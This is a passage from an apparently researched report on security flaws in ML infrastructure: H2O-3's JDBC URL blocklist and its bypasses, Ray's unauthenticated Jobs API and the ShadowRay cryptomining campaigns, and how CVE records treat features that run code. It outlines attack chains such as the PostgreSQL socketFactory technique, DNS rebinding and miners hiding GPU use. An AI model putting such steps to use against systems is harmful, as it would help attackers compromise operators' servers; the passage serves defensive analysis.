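H2O-3 can also import a table from a database. The user sends the server a table name, a username, a password and a connection URL. The URL gives the type of database, its location and any extra parameters. Java programs connect to databases through a common interface called JDBC, which uses a separate library, called a driver, to connect to each type of database. H2O-3 passes the URL to Java, which picks the matching driver.

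Most of the extra parameters are harmless, such as a time limit, but some name a Java class for the driver to load or let the database request local files from the client. Whoever writes the URL can therefore control much more than where the data comes from. An attacker who also runs the database can control its responses.

Aftersnows reported in *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Unrestricted JDBC Connection* that H2O-3 opened JDBC connections with a function, `getConnectionSafe`, that placed no restrictions on the URL. INCIBE recorded the flaw on 6 September 2024 in *CVE-2024-45758* (2024), with a severity score of 9.1, for versions through 3.46.0.4. A second record, CVE-2024-10553, covers the same import function and another that saves tables to Hive, a database system for Hadoop.

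Vulnerability databases list different fixed versions for CVE-2024-10553. GitLab lists 3.46.0.6, while OSV's *CVE-2024-10553*, which copies the original CVE record, lists 3.47.0. H2O.ai was still numbering its releases 3.46.0.x in 2026, so an administrator waiting for 3.47.0 would have waited more than a year. Aikido also lists 3.46.0.6 as the fix for the earlier record. That version is almost certainly correct, though the fix was incomplete.

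H2O.ai had added a blocklist of parameters that H2O-3 refuses to pass on. SonicWall found that by version 3.46.0.9 the list covered dangerous parameters for MySQL and a few for H2, a small Java database unrelated to H2O. Attackers could still get forbidden parameters past the list in two ways.

One way to get forbidden names past a check was to encode them twice. In a web address, a percent sign followed by a code can stand for a character, and the percent sign can itself be encoded this way. A check that decodes the address once may then see harmless text, while a program that decodes it again sees the forbidden name. OSV's *GHSA-5w3j-gwgh-4rfv* (September 2025) reports that this double encoding worked against H2O-3 up to version 3.46.0.7. Corgea lists the vulnerability as CVE-2025-6544 and links to the source code change that fixed it.

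The other way was to use a different database. As NVD's *CVE-2026-3960 Detail* explains, an attacker could write a URL for PostgreSQL, whose driver has dangerous parameters of its own. One of them, `socketFactory`, names a class that the driver should use to open network connections, and another supplies a piece of text for that class. SonicWall describes how the attack works:

1. The attacker names a class from Spring, a popular Java framework, which has nothing to do with network connections. The text is the address of a file on the attacker's web server.
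2. H2O-3 checks the URL against its blocklist, finds no forbidden parameter and passes the URL to the PostgreSQL driver.
3. The driver creates an object of the Spring class and hands it the address.
4. The Spring class downloads the file, which is a list of objects to create, and creates them. One of them starts a program on the server.

SonicWall's researchers reproduced this attack on version 3.46.0.9 with a single request and no login. It works only if the server has both the PostgreSQL driver and Spring installed. SonicWall supports its claim that this is common with plausible examples rather than a count. It lists an old PostgreSQL driver as an optional condition, but it also says that versions from 42.7 on check the class before creating the object, which would stop this attack. The score of 9.8 is therefore right for a server that meets all the conditions but too high for many others.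 SonicWall sells firewalls and advertises a detection rule for the attack on the same page as its findings.

H2O.ai fixed the flaw in version 3.46.0.10 on 12 March 2026. Its *Release notes for 3.46.0.10* (2026) describe the change as adding "vulnerable PostgreSQL JDBC parameters to default disallowed parameters". SonicWall's researchers sent the same request to the new version and got an error that named the forbidden parameter. The developers also added a MySQL parameter they had missed to the disallowed list, and wrote three automated tests that try the attack.

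### Why the blocklist kept failing

To keep a blocklist complete, H2O.ai's developers have to know every dangerous parameter of every driver that a customer might install. Third parties write those drivers and can add parameters in any release. The developers also have to recognize each parameter however an attacker spells it. A single omission leaves the server open, and nobody notices until a researcher or an attacker finds it. The 2026 fix has the same weakness, since a driver for another database may have dangerous parameters that are not on the list.

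With an allowlist, H2O-3 would accept only parameters that the developers had checked, such as time limits and encryption settings. They would forget some useful ones, but users would complain when legitimate connections failed, and someone could then add the missing parameters. New parameters in a driver would stay blocked until someone had looked at them.

Apache Druid, an open-source analytics database that also connects to other databases by URL, works this way. Its developers' reference page *Class ConnectionUriUtils* describes a function that extracts the parameters from a URL by loading the target database's driver and using it to parse the URL. Another function compares the parameters with a set of allowed ones. Druid therefore checks the same names that the driver will later act on, which is a good defense against disguises like double encoding.

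A blocklist has the advantage of rarely breaking anything. H2O.ai could add the PostgreSQL parameters in a minor release without asking which other parameters customers relied on. That is reasonable as an emergency measure, but by March 2026 eighteen months had passed since the first CVE for these URLs.

Allowlists can also contain mistakes. Someone has to check each class or parameter before adding it, and skops' developers had to remove types they had once trusted. But each mistake is in an entry the developers wrote themselves, so they know where to look.

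### What a legitimate user can still do

A complete set of patches would still leave H2O-3's weaknesses in different states, because some of them are part of what the server is for:

| Weakness | CVE | H2O.ai's response | What deals with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing files | CVE-2023-6038, CVE-2023-6569 | Optional filter in 3.46.0.1 | A setting, plus a login and limited permissions for the server |
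| POJO import | CVE-2023-6016 | Off by default from 3.46.0.1 | A changed default, or isolation for people who need POJOs |
| Turning POJO import on remotely | CVE-2026-8752 | No fix listed in June 2026 | A patch |
| Java objects in Iced models | CVE-2024-6960 | No fix listed | A patch, with an allowlist of classes |
| Database URLs | CVE-2024-45758, CVE-2024-10553, CVE-2025-6544, CVE-2026-3960 | Blocklist, last extended in 3.46.0.10 | A patch, preferably with an allowlist of parameters |

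Requiring a login, as SonicWall recommends, would keep strangers from exploiting any of the five flaws, but it does little to stop colleagues who share a cluster. H2O-3 has no separate permissions, so a person who should only be able to run predictions can also import models, read the files of whoever started the server and connect it to databases. H2O.ai says each user should have their own cluster. If each cluster also runs under its user's own account, most of these flaws don't let a legitimate user do anything they couldn't already do.

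That arrangement does not protect a user who imports a malicious model from somebody else. Anyone with a legitimate reason to load POJOs has to turn the feature on, and the server then compiles any Java they import, including a stranger's. Even with POJO import off, a stranger's binary model is just as dangerous while H2O-3 accepts every class. MOJOs are the best choice for outside models if the user can check that the file really is a MOJO, because `upload_mojo` also accepts POJOs when the feature is on.

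In 2026 H2O.ai announced that it would split H2O-3 into open-source and commercial editions. According to *Changes coming to H2O-3 open source*, software for running MOJOs and support for Hadoop, Kubernetes and Spark will move from version 3.46.0.12 to the commercial edition, H2O-3 Secure. The company introduced that edition in response to customers who wanted features such as role-based access control and isolation between workloads, which the open-source server's threat model does not include. The open-source edition will keep AutoML, the REST API and support for single machines and local clusters, so it will more closely fit the single user that H2O.ai has always assumed.

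H2O.ai promises to release critical fixes, and fixes for flaws that attackers are already using, to open-source users as soon as they exist. Other security fixes will follow its normal schedule, and a fix for CVE-2026-8752 could be among them if the company goes by the medium score. H2O.ai also tells people who depend on the components being removed that everything will keep running if they stay on version 3.46.0.11. This is true, but they will not get any security fixes that H2O.ai publishes in later open-source versions.

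## Pipeline servers that run jobs without a login

Most people can use H2O-3 without POJO import, so H2O.ai could turn it off by default. A pipeline server has to execute code, because its purpose is to run data scientists' newly written training programs. A legitimate program may read company datasets, install packages, start other programs and send results over the network. As with POJOs, no filter can reliably tell such a program from a malicious one. Developers of the server can still control who submits programs and what those programs can access while running.

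A login controls who can submit jobs to a pipeline server. Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorization determines what that person may do. H2O-3, for example, can authenticate its users but gives them all the same permissions.

JFrog found that Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow, which run users' code by design, were open to anyone on the network by default. Its researchers had hoped to find strong logins and separate roles on such servers. Users who wanted a login had to set up a separate program, such as a reverse proxy, which can receive all requests and pass on only those from people who have logged in. Some of the platforms JFrog studied required pipelines to run in a container, but others did not.

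The findings on these three projects date from August 2024, and later releases may have different defaults. Ray, another platform that JFrog discussed, has since changed its defaults, but only after years of attacks. Administrators can check their own installation by trying to submit a harmless job from another machine without logging in.

### Ray and CVE-2023-48022

Ray is an open-source framework for running Python programs across many machines, and the company Anyscale maintains it. AI developers use it to train and serve models that are too large for one computer. A Ray cluster consists of a head node, which coordinates the work, and worker nodes, which do most of it.

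People can monitor a Ray cluster through its dashboard, a web page on port 8265. The same port offers the Jobs API, which lets other programs submit work. Each request contains a plain-text command, which Ray runs on the cluster. The command often starts a Python script, but it can be anything the operating system accepts. Before November 2025, Ray could not check who had sent the request.

In late 2023, Bishop Fox, Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five vulnerabilities in Ray. Anyscale fixed four of them in version 2.8.1 but disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, which concerns the Jobs API. Bishop Fox classified it as missing authentication for a critical function, and it has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. An attacker could submit and delete jobs, access the operating system of every node and, in a typical Amazon cloud installation, try to get the cluster's cloud credentials.

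The public record, reproduced in OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), includes Anyscale's objection that the report is irrelevant because Ray, according to its documentation, "is not intended for use outside of a strictly controlled network environment". H2O.ai makes a similar assumption about H2O-3. According to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, Anyscale also had a practical reason for not yet adding authorization. It accepted that it would have to do so at some point, but expected the work to be complicated and possibly to break existing programs.

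JFrog called the network requirement unreasonable for a daemon, a program that waits in the background for requests. It thought very few people who deploy Ray could enforce the requirement, but gave no figures to support this. Part of the requirement is fairly easy to meet, since an ordinary firewall rule can keep a port off the internet. Strictly controlling the internal network is much harder, because one infected laptop can let an attacker in. JFrog's objection is strongest for internal networks, where many users install a platform and expect it to have its own login.

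### The ShadowRay attacks

Many operators left their Ray clusters open to the internet. In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that attackers were submitting jobs to these clusters. Oligo named the vulnerability ShadowRay, and others now use the name for the attacks as well. It had found hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many machines, and estimated that thousands of servers were compromised. The victims included medical companies, video analytics companies and universities.

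Oligo wrote that the attacks had lasted at least seven months, but the evidence for the start date is indirect. The first cryptocurrency miner it noticed dated from 21 February 2024. Public scanning data showed that an IP address in that case had accepted connections on the relevant port since 5 September 2023, so the attack might have begun then, before the vulnerability became public. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a catalog of known attack campaigns, also gives September 2023 as the first sighting, but it cites a source for the date and adds no new evidence.

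The attackers mostly wanted computing power. They installed programs that mine cryptocurrency, and one reached 148th place among 3,216 miners in a shared pool. Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power at risk were worth almost a billion dollars, based on rental prices of up to $858,480 a year for a single Amazon machine with graphics processors (GPUs). The estimate is therefore a better measure of the target's size than of the attackers' earnings.

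Oligo also found many credentials on the clusters, including database passwords, private keys for remote logins, and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Some were Hugging Face tokens that would let an attacker replace a company's published models with ones that could run the attacker's code on the machine of anyone who loaded them. Many of the clusters ran with root privileges, the highest level of access on a Linux machine.

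Some operators had no clear warning of the risk. Oligo found that many ready-made templates for installing Ray in the cloud made the dashboard listen on all network interfaces. Oligo also said that Ray's own guide for Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, encouraged people to expose the dashboard. Industry experts Oligo consulted did not know that the dashboard included the Jobs API. Many security scanners also skipped the vulnerability because its record was tagged "disputed".

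TechTarget reported that Anyscale had received no reports of exploitation. However, according to Security Boulevard's *Hundreds of Clusters Attacked Due to Unpatched Flaw in Ray AI Framework* (2024), the company acknowledged that Oligo had told it about attacks, and it released a free tool for finding exposed clusters. The tool contacts an Anyscale server, which checks whether the cluster's ports are open to the outside. This could help operators who suspected a problem, but Ray still accepted jobs from anyone who could reach it.

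### The campaign of 2025

In early November 2025, Oligo found attackers using the same vulnerability again. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, published its findings on 18 November and suggested that this campaign might have begun in September 2024. The attackers used Ray's normal functions at almost every stage:

1. They sent jobs to Ray dashboards across the internet. Each job made the server contact an address that the attackers were watching, which told them that the server had run the command.
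2. They submitted further jobs to find out how many processors and GPUs the cluster had.
3. They used Ray's scheduler, which assigns work to machines, to run their program on every node.
4. They installed miners and had the compromised machines download new instructions every 15 minutes.

When a command failed, the attackers could read the error message in Ray's job log and correct their next attempt. They limited their processor use to about 60 percent so the cluster's owners would be less likely to notice. They also hid their GPU use from Ray's monitoring and shut down miners that rival groups had installed. Lumelsky and Elbaz concluded from the comments and structure of the attackers' code that a language model had probably written much of it.

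Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand in its earlier research. Attackers had not necessarily taken over these servers, and Oligo says that some were honeypots, decoys that researchers run to observe attackers. The size of the increase is uncertain because Oligo also describes it as tenfold in a caption to the same article, which would imply about 20,000 servers at the start. Even so, many more operators had evidently failed to keep Ray on a controlled network, at least 18 months after Oligo's first warning.

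The attackers distributed their code through GitLab, which removed their account on 5 November. By 10 November they had moved to a GitHub repository, and when that was removed a week later, they created another the same day. The removals interrupted the supply of malicious code, but anyone else could still run jobs on the clusters.

Lumelsky and Elbaz thought that the attackers behind this campaign were new. *TeamPCP Traced Back to 2020 Cryptojacking Operation* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Oligo has since linked the campaign to a group called TeamPCP and to cryptocurrency mining operations going back to 2020. Attacks continued into late 2026. In November, The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) described attackers who installed miners through an exposed Ray job agent. They also altered the NVIDIA software library that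 reports GPU use, so an administrator checking for unexplained activity might not see the mining.

### The login that Ray added

On 21 November 2025, three days after Oligo's second report, Anyscale announced a login for Ray. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) described authentication as a layer that Ray's security had lacked. Users previously had to rely on network isolation or their own proxies.

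The login uses a token, a secret string that works like a password. The cluster's machines, and the people and programs that use it, all share the same token. Ray checks the token on requests to the dashboard and the Jobs API and on messages between the cluster's own components, and rejects any request without it.

Saglam wrote that the feature would ship as "an opt-out", but in version 2.52.0 it was off unless someone set the environment variable `RAY_AUTH_MODE` to `token`. This default received its own CVE, CVE-2025-34351, which was Ray's second for much the same exposure. It was easier to classify than the first because an insecure default is a recognized type of weakness. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* gives it a severity score of 9.3 and credits the finding to Jonathan Leitschuh. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-34351*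 (2025), Anyscale replied that it planned to turn the login on by default in a future release.

Ray had no login until 2.52.0, and even then an administrator had to turn it on. But OSV lists 2.49.2 as the last version affected by the older CVE, so an administrator could wrongly conclude that 2.50 is safe. Averlon's *CVE-2023-48022* reproduces a newer wording of the CVE record, which keeps Anyscale's objection and adds that users of 2.52.0 and later can choose token authentication.

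Anyscale then changed the default in stages:

| Ray version | What happens if nobody changes the settings |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | Ray has no login |
| 2.52.0, November 2025 | The login is available but off |
| 2.59, later in 2026 | The login is on for a local cluster started from Python with `ray.init()`. With `ray start --head`, it is on only if a token already exists |
| 2.61 | The login is on for every cluster |

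In late November 2026, the newest Ray release on PyPI was 2.60.1, so the last stage had not yet arrived. An administrator who ran `ray start --head` to start a head node on a new server still got a warning and a cluster without a login. Clusters that span many machines are the most valuable to attackers but will be the last to get the safer default.

The delay exists because, on a cluster with many machines, somebody has to copy the token to every node and client before nodes can join or users can connect. Ray's documentation therefore tells administrators to arrange this before they upgrade to 2.61. A cluster on one machine doesn't need this step because it can create a token and read it from the user's home folder.

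From version 2.61, a Ray head node will not start without a token. Administrators can still turn the login off, but they have to do so on every node and client. Ray's documentation for that version says Ray logs a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster's ports can run code on it.

Teams that followed the older advice and put their own login in front of Ray may have to make their proxy remove the Authorization header or start using Ray's tokens. If the token login is off, Ray's dashboard rejects any request with that header, which proxies often use to pass on login details.

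### An attack through the browser

CVE-2025-62593 could expose a Ray server to attack even when only its own machine could reach it, a setup that might seem to meet Anyscale's requirement for a controlled network. Saglam (2026) explains in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that a malicious web page or advertisement could run commands on the laptop of a developer who was using Ray.

The attack used DNS rebinding. DNS translates a website's name into a numerical network address. Browsers normally restrict how a page from one site exchanges data with another. In DNS rebinding, the attacker first points their site's name to its real address, so that the browser loads the page, and then points the name to the victim's own machine. Because the name hasn't changed, the browser treats Ray as part of the attacker's site.

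Ray tried to block requests from web pages by checking the User-Agent header, which identifies the browser. It rejected requests whose header began with "Mozilla", as browsers' headers normally do. Firefox and Safari allow a page to change this header, so the attacker's page could pass the check. Chrome did not allow this and was not vulnerable to this attack.

This flaw was an implementation vulnerability, and users could fix it by upgrading to version 2.52.0, which replaced the check with a better one. Saglam also recommends the token login, because a malicious page that gets past the browser's protections still doesn't have the token. On 17 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with it.

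### A mistake or a documented design

JFrog classed missing authentication as an implementation vulnerability, and Ray's later history supports JFrog's demand for a fix. Users can submit the same jobs with the token login on as they could before, so adding a login doesn't damage the product, whereas fixing the unpickle function JFrog discussed would have.

The argument that users had fair warning is also weak. Ray's documentation stated the network requirement, but the warning is of limited use because installation templates lead people to break that requirement and experts don't know that the Jobs API exists. Anyscale's view also moved towards JFrog's. In 2023 Anyscale called the behavior a feature and the report irrelevant, but two years later it described authentication as a missing layer and promised to make Ray secure by default.

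Anyscale still has a reasonable case, because the Jobs API worked as its developers intended and a stranger on the internet could reach it only if somebody had opened the port. Ray is often one component of a larger system that may already have its own login, as Anyscale's paid service does, and a second login would add little. If Anyscale had turned on authentication in a minor security release, many clusters would have stopped working until administrators distributed tokens. Anyscale has spent a year on the change, which suggests that its concern about breaking programs was not just an excuse, though the company could have started sooner.

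Commercial interests may have influenced both sides. Anyscale sells a hosted version of Ray that handles authentication for its customers, so it had less reason to hurry to add authentication to the free version. Oligo sells protection against attacks that scanners miss, and publicity about a "shadow vulnerability" with no patch helps it sell that protection. But Anyscale agrees with Oligo's main technical claim, that anyone who could reach the Jobs API could run code.

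Ray's missing login is better described as a design flaw, the category Arce and colleagues use, than as JFrog's "implementation vulnerability" or Anyscale's "feature". Nobody made a coding mistake, as Anyscale says, but JFrog is right that Ray's developers should have dealt with the problem. They could add a login once for everybody, but in the documentation they asked each operator to build the protection separately. The number of exposed servers in 2025 is good evidence that this approach had failed, even if only a fraction of them were vulnerable.

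The count doesn't prove JFrog's stronger claim that very few operators can control their networks. An internet scan finds only exposed clusters, and nobody knows how many others run safely behind firewalls.

### What a login leaves

A token stops people without credentials from submitting jobs, whether they connect from the internet or have already reached the company network. It doesn't limit what a job can do, so anyone with the token can run any command on the cluster, as root if the cluster runs as root.

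The token is also fairly easy to steal. Ray normally stores it as plain text in the user's home folder, where any program running under that user's account can read it. If a data scientist loads a malicious pickle file on a laptop, its code can copy the token and submit jobs to the company's cluster. Ray also sends the token unencrypted over ordinary HTTP, so anyone who can watch the network traffic can copy it. Ray's documentation therefore advises against exposing a cluster to the internet without encryption, even with the login on.

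A stolen token has no expiry date and works for as long as the cluster runs. When an administrator suspects a theft or an employee leaves, the administrator has to restart the cluster with a new token and give it to every legitimate user. Because everyone shares the token, an administrator can't use it to tell who submitted a job, or to let someone view results without also letting them run code.

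Ray's developers also have to make sure the login covers new features. *Token Authentication*, a design document for Ray's developers, explains that some kinds of internal service get the token check automatically, but a developer has to add it by hand to each new HTTP service. MLflow's developers had a similar arrangement for their pickle setting and repeatedly found loaders without a check. If Ray's developers forget a check, it will be a conventional bug that a patch can fix.

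Ray's guide describes how teams that run Ray on Kubernetes can use Kubernetes' own permissions instead of sharing a single token among users. Administrators can grant these permissions to one person and later withdraw them without affecting anyone else. An employee with permission to submit jobs can still submit a malicious one, as can an attacker who has stolen that employee's Kubernetes credentials. Saglam therefore advises users to keep Ray inside a tightly restricted network even after they turn on a login.

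## How CVE records treat features that run code

Anyscale disputed the CVE for Ray's Jobs API, and the record still includes its objection. Unsafe model loading raises the same question of whether intended behavior can count as a vulnerability, because a loader that runs code from a pickle file works as its developers intended. Organizations have answered that question differently, so the same MLflow release can look vulnerable in one database and safe in another.

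### Who assigns CVE numbers

The CVE Program authorizes organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign CVE numbers and publish the records. Software vendors, security researchers, national response teams and companies that pay for bug reports can be CNAs. JFrog, HiddenLayer and huntr each assign numbers.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the CNA whose remit best fits the product, often the vendor, the first chance to assign a CVE number. If a flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organization called a Root must decide whether there is a vulnerability and, if there is, direct another CNA to assign a number. A vendor therefore can't keep a public flaw out of the database by refusing. It has more influence over an unpublished flaw, because if it decides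 that no vulnerability exists, anyone who disagrees has to start a dispute. If it accepts the vulnerability but chooses not to assign a number, another CNA can assign one without a dispute.

### What the rules say about defaults and warnings

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to do harm, including behavior that violates "an explicit or implicit security policy". The statsmodels loader that ignored MLflow's pickle setting was an easy case because MLflow had explicitly promised to block pickle files. Without such a promise, a CNA has to decide what users could reasonably expect, and most people probably don't expect a model to run a stranger's commands when they open it.

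The August 2026 revision expanded the guidance on insecure defaults:

- CNAs should treat a default as a vulnerability if it lets an attacker exploit the product directly, or if it causes surprising behavior that the documentation doesn't properly explain.
- They may decide otherwise if the default is consistently well documented and widely known.
- They should not count a well-documented change that an authorized user makes to the defaults.
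- If a vendor changes a default to address a vulnerability, CNAs should agree that there was one.

In these rules "should" is a recommendation and "may" leaves the choice open, so good documentation allows a CNA to refuse a CVE number but doesn't oblige it to. This partly supports JFrog's argument that a library with a clear warning about pickle needs no CVE. However, the default must also be widely known among users, and JFrog's main worry was that people in machine learning don't yet know which operations are dangerous. By that test, many of the inherent vulnerabilities JFrog describes should get a CVE.

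JFrog's other reason, that nobody could fix such a function without damaging the library, is irrelevant under the rules because CNAs should assign numbers whether or not a fix exists. A CNA that honestly can't decide should still assign one, so that people have a shared name for the problem and can discuss it. JFrog instead treats a CVE mainly as notice that something needs a patch.

Another rule covers products that are vulnerable because of how they use somebody else's technology, as MLflow uses pickle. Each vulnerable product gets its own CVE if the technology can be used securely. Otherwise, a single CVE has to cover them all. Python's documentation describes a restricted loader for pickle, so separate CVEs for MLflow are easier to defend. If no program could load pickle safely, the rule would call for one CVE for pickle itself.

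The current rules do not apply retroactively. According to VulDB's *CNA Rules*, version 4.0 took effect on 8 August 2024, so an older version was in force when huntr assigned its number for H2O-3's model import in 2023 and HiddenLayer assigned its numbers for MLflow's loaders in June 2024. The current rules are a guide to how a CNA should handle a similar case today.

### What a disputed tag does

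A vendor that disagrees with a CVE can ask for a "disputed" tag. The record stays public with an explanation of the disagreement, and members of the CVE Program must show the tag and the explanation when they display the record. As the We Speak CVE podcast's *CVE Records States and Tags* explains, the tag can be temporary or stay indefinitely. Rejecting a record is a separate step, taken for example when a CNA concludes that there was never a vulnerability.

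The CVE Board has not settled how to handle permanently disputed records. At one meeting, some people suggested that a group with several perspectives should make a final decision. Others preferred to keep showing both sides and let each organization judge the risk in its own circumstances. The second approach works only if operators see the record, and Oligo found that many scanners skipped Ray's record because it was tagged "disputed".

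CVE records are rarely tagged as disputed. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* counted 31,103 records for 2023, of which 126 were marked as disputed at the time of the count. Another 17 had been disputed before a CNA rejected them. Vendors may disagree with more records than they dispute, since some may find the dispute process too much trouble or never hear of it.

H2O.ai's record has no such tag. GCVE's *H2O Remote Code Execution via POJO Model Import* (2023) reproduces the record for CVE-2023-6016, in which huntr classified the import feature as a code injection flaw. H2O.ai later turned the feature off by default. Under the current rules, that change would give other CNAs a reason to accept that the old default was a vulnerability.

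### Policies that leave protection to the user

HiddenLayer found the MLflow loader flaws and also assigned their CVE numbers, as OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-37052* (2024) shows for one of the scikit-learn records. The CVE Program allows this, which lets researchers publish when a vendor is slow to respond. But HiddenLayer sells protection against malicious models, so it has an interest in treating the flaws as vulnerabilities.

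Some maintainers openly reject responsibility for securing features that run code. XGBoost, a library for models made of many decision trees, uses pickle in several places, including to share Python objects between machines. According to its *Security disclosure*, the library "is not designed to protect against pickle data from an untrusted source", and users should secure the network themselves.

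XGBoost's developers take a similar position on model files that don't contain pickle. An attacker can change a number in a JSON model to make the library read outside its own memory and crash. The developers acknowledge they could check these files more strictly, but say checking for every possible problem is impractical. They expect operators to rely on the operating system's protections and to test models in an isolated environment first. This is less convincing than their position on pickle, because Python has to follow a pickle file's instructions to load it, while no legitimate XGBoost model needs to point outside its own tree.

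Apache Spark's *Spark ML Model Security* also makes users responsible for checking the models they load. It treats loading a model as equivalent to loading executable code, and tells organizations to assess a model as they would any other third-party software. This is sound advice for a company with a security team, but a data scientist working alone is unlikely to follow it when trying ten models in an afternoon.

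MLflow's *Security Policy* explains how to report a vulnerability but doesn't mention model loading. Warnings about that are in the documentation for particular flavors and settings. A researcher who finds another way to run code from a model has to work out from those pages whether the maintainers will consider it a bug. A sentence like XGBoost's would save researchers and maintainers time, though it would not stop another CNA from assigning a CVE number.

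### Whether MLflow's loaders became safe after version 2.14.1

The original CVE record for one scikit-learn flaw, as reproduced by GCVE (2024), lists every MLflow version from 1.1.0 onwards as affected. In *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting mlflow package* (2024), Snyk, which sells a vulnerability scanner, states that no MLflow version fixes the PyFunc flaw.

Two entries published in a database of Python advisories in July 2026 seem to contradict this. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1643* (2026) covers a scikit-learn flaw and gives 2.14.1 as the last affected version. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1644* (2026) gives the same version for a LightGBM flaw. Neither entry lists a fixed version.

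MLflow 3.18.0, released in November 2026, still loads pickle and cloudpickle models unless an administrator forbids it. MLflow now saves scikit-learn models in the skops format by default, but this gives little protection because an attacker can choose another format. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2024) already included a version of the attack that explicitly selected pickle.

The 2.14.1 limit most likely dates from 2024. It already appears in Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2024-37052 mlflow* (2024), a copy of GitHub's advisory last changed on 21 June 2024. Version 2.14.1 was probably the newest release when GitHub reviewed the advisory, and the limit appears to have carried over to the later entries.

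The record for the PyTorch loader supports this explanation. GitLab's *CVE-2024-37059* (2024) lists an update on 29 September 2025, and GitHub's version, available as OSV's *MLFlow unsafe deserialization* (2024), now lists 3.4.0 as the last affected release. Someone seems to have moved the limit forward for PyTorch but not for scikit-learn or LightGBM. The new limit is also wrong, because MLflow still allows pickled PyTorch models by default after 3.4.0.

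Chainguard, a company that maintains secure software packages, made a similar mistake. Its *CGA-92hc-jqrg-xcvw* first marked CVE-2024-37053, the second scikit-learn flaw, as fixed in Chainguard's package of MLflow 2.13.2. The company later changed the status to "Pending upstream fix", noted that the latest versions were affected, and alerted MLflow's developers.

OSV withdrew its record of that flaw on 4 May 2026. The record, *CVE-2024-37053* (2024), gives no reason. The withdrawal was probably routine cleanup, not a judgment that the flaw was fixed or never existed. A program had generated the record from the original CVE, and OSV could not convert "1.1.0 or newer" into a range of releases. Without a usable range or package name, the record was of little use to a scanner. The CVE remained in place, and the July entry for scikit-learn repeats the withdrawn record's description word for word.

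### What a vulnerability scanner tells the operator

A typical scanner lists the packages installed on a machine and compares their versions with those in a vulnerability database. It doesn't usually check whether anyone loads models from strangers, or whether an administrator has configured MLflow to reject pickle files. Its results therefore depend heavily on the version range in the CVE record.

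| Record | Flavor | Affected versions listed | Likely result for MLflow 3.18.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CVE record (GCVE) | scikit-learn | 1.1.0 onwards | Warning |
| Snyk | PyFunc | 0.9.0 onwards | Warning |
| OSV, PYSEC-2026-1643 | scikit-learn | 1.1.0 to 2.14.1 | No warning |
| OSV, PYSEC-2026-1644 | LightGBM | 1.23.0 to 2.14.1 | No warning |
| OSV, copy of GitHub's record | PyTorch | 0.5.0 to 3.4.0 | No warning |

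If an operator's scanner relies on the July entries, upgrading from 2.14.1 to 2.14.2 removes the warnings about scikit-learn and LightGBM, but a malicious model still runs its code. This is the more dangerous error because the operator has upgraded in response to the warnings and has good reason to think the problem is solved.

An open-ended range is more accurate, but the warning then appears after every upgrade, even if the administrator has set `MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION` to false and MLflow blocks the malicious pickle file. People usually set the scanner to ignore a permanent warning. They could then miss a later change to the record, such as the addition of a fixed version if MLflow ever blocks model code by default.

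The H2O-3 record is even harder for a program to use because it lists the affected versions as everything up to "latest", which could mean the newest release in November 2023 or the newest release today. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) doesn't give a version number either. A scanner may therefore warn about every H2O-3 release or about none, and it can't report that POJO import has been off by default since 3.46.0.1. The current rules would support naming that release as the fix, since an administrator who turns a documented feature back on is not using a vulnerable default.

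A severity score alone is not enough to judge how urgent a warning is. The MLflow loader flaws are rated high and H2O-3's import flaw critical, but the estimated chance that attackers will exploit them within the next 30 days differs much more. Snyk lists 0.28 percent for MLflow's PyFunc flaw, while GCVE listed about 31 percent for the H2O-3 flaw in November 2026. The gap is plausible because an attacker can send a model straight to an exposed H2O-3 server but has to wait for a victim to load one in MLflow. Neither estimate accounts for the operator's own network or where the operator gets its models.

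Operators will also get fewer independent checks on CVE records. The US standards agency NIST runs NVD and used to add its own severity scores to many records. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that NIST would no longer routinely score records that the CNA had already scored. NIST will also reanalyze a changed record only if the change materially affects the data NIST adds. A CNA's mistake is therefore more likely to reach scanners uncorrected.

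For features that run code by design, a version number is less useful to an operator than knowing whether the machine loads models from people outside the company, which formats it accepts, and whether the setting that blocks model code is turned on.

### Why MLflow has more CVEs than Jenkins

In August 2024 JFrog called MLflow's 38 critical and high-severity CVEs in two years "a huge amount". Jenkins had far fewer, two of them critical, compared with 15 critical CVEs for MLflow. JFrog took the difference as evidence that MLOps platforms were immature.

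Some of the 38 records probably don't meet JFrog's own standard for a CVE. If JFrog counted up to the date of publication, its total included HiddenLayer's eight loader records, all rated high, which would be about a third of MLflow's 23 high-severity records. Those eight describe the same kind of code execution on loading that JFrog called inherent and said does not get a CVE. If HiddenLayer had shared that view, MLflow would have appeared safer without any change to its code.

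CVE counts can also leave out serious flaws. JFrog found that a user of ZenML Cloud, a hosted MLOps service, who had permission to view a server could gain full control of it. The flaw received no CVE because it was in a cloud application. Under the current rules, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can't refuse to assign a CVE number only because the product runs in the cloud.

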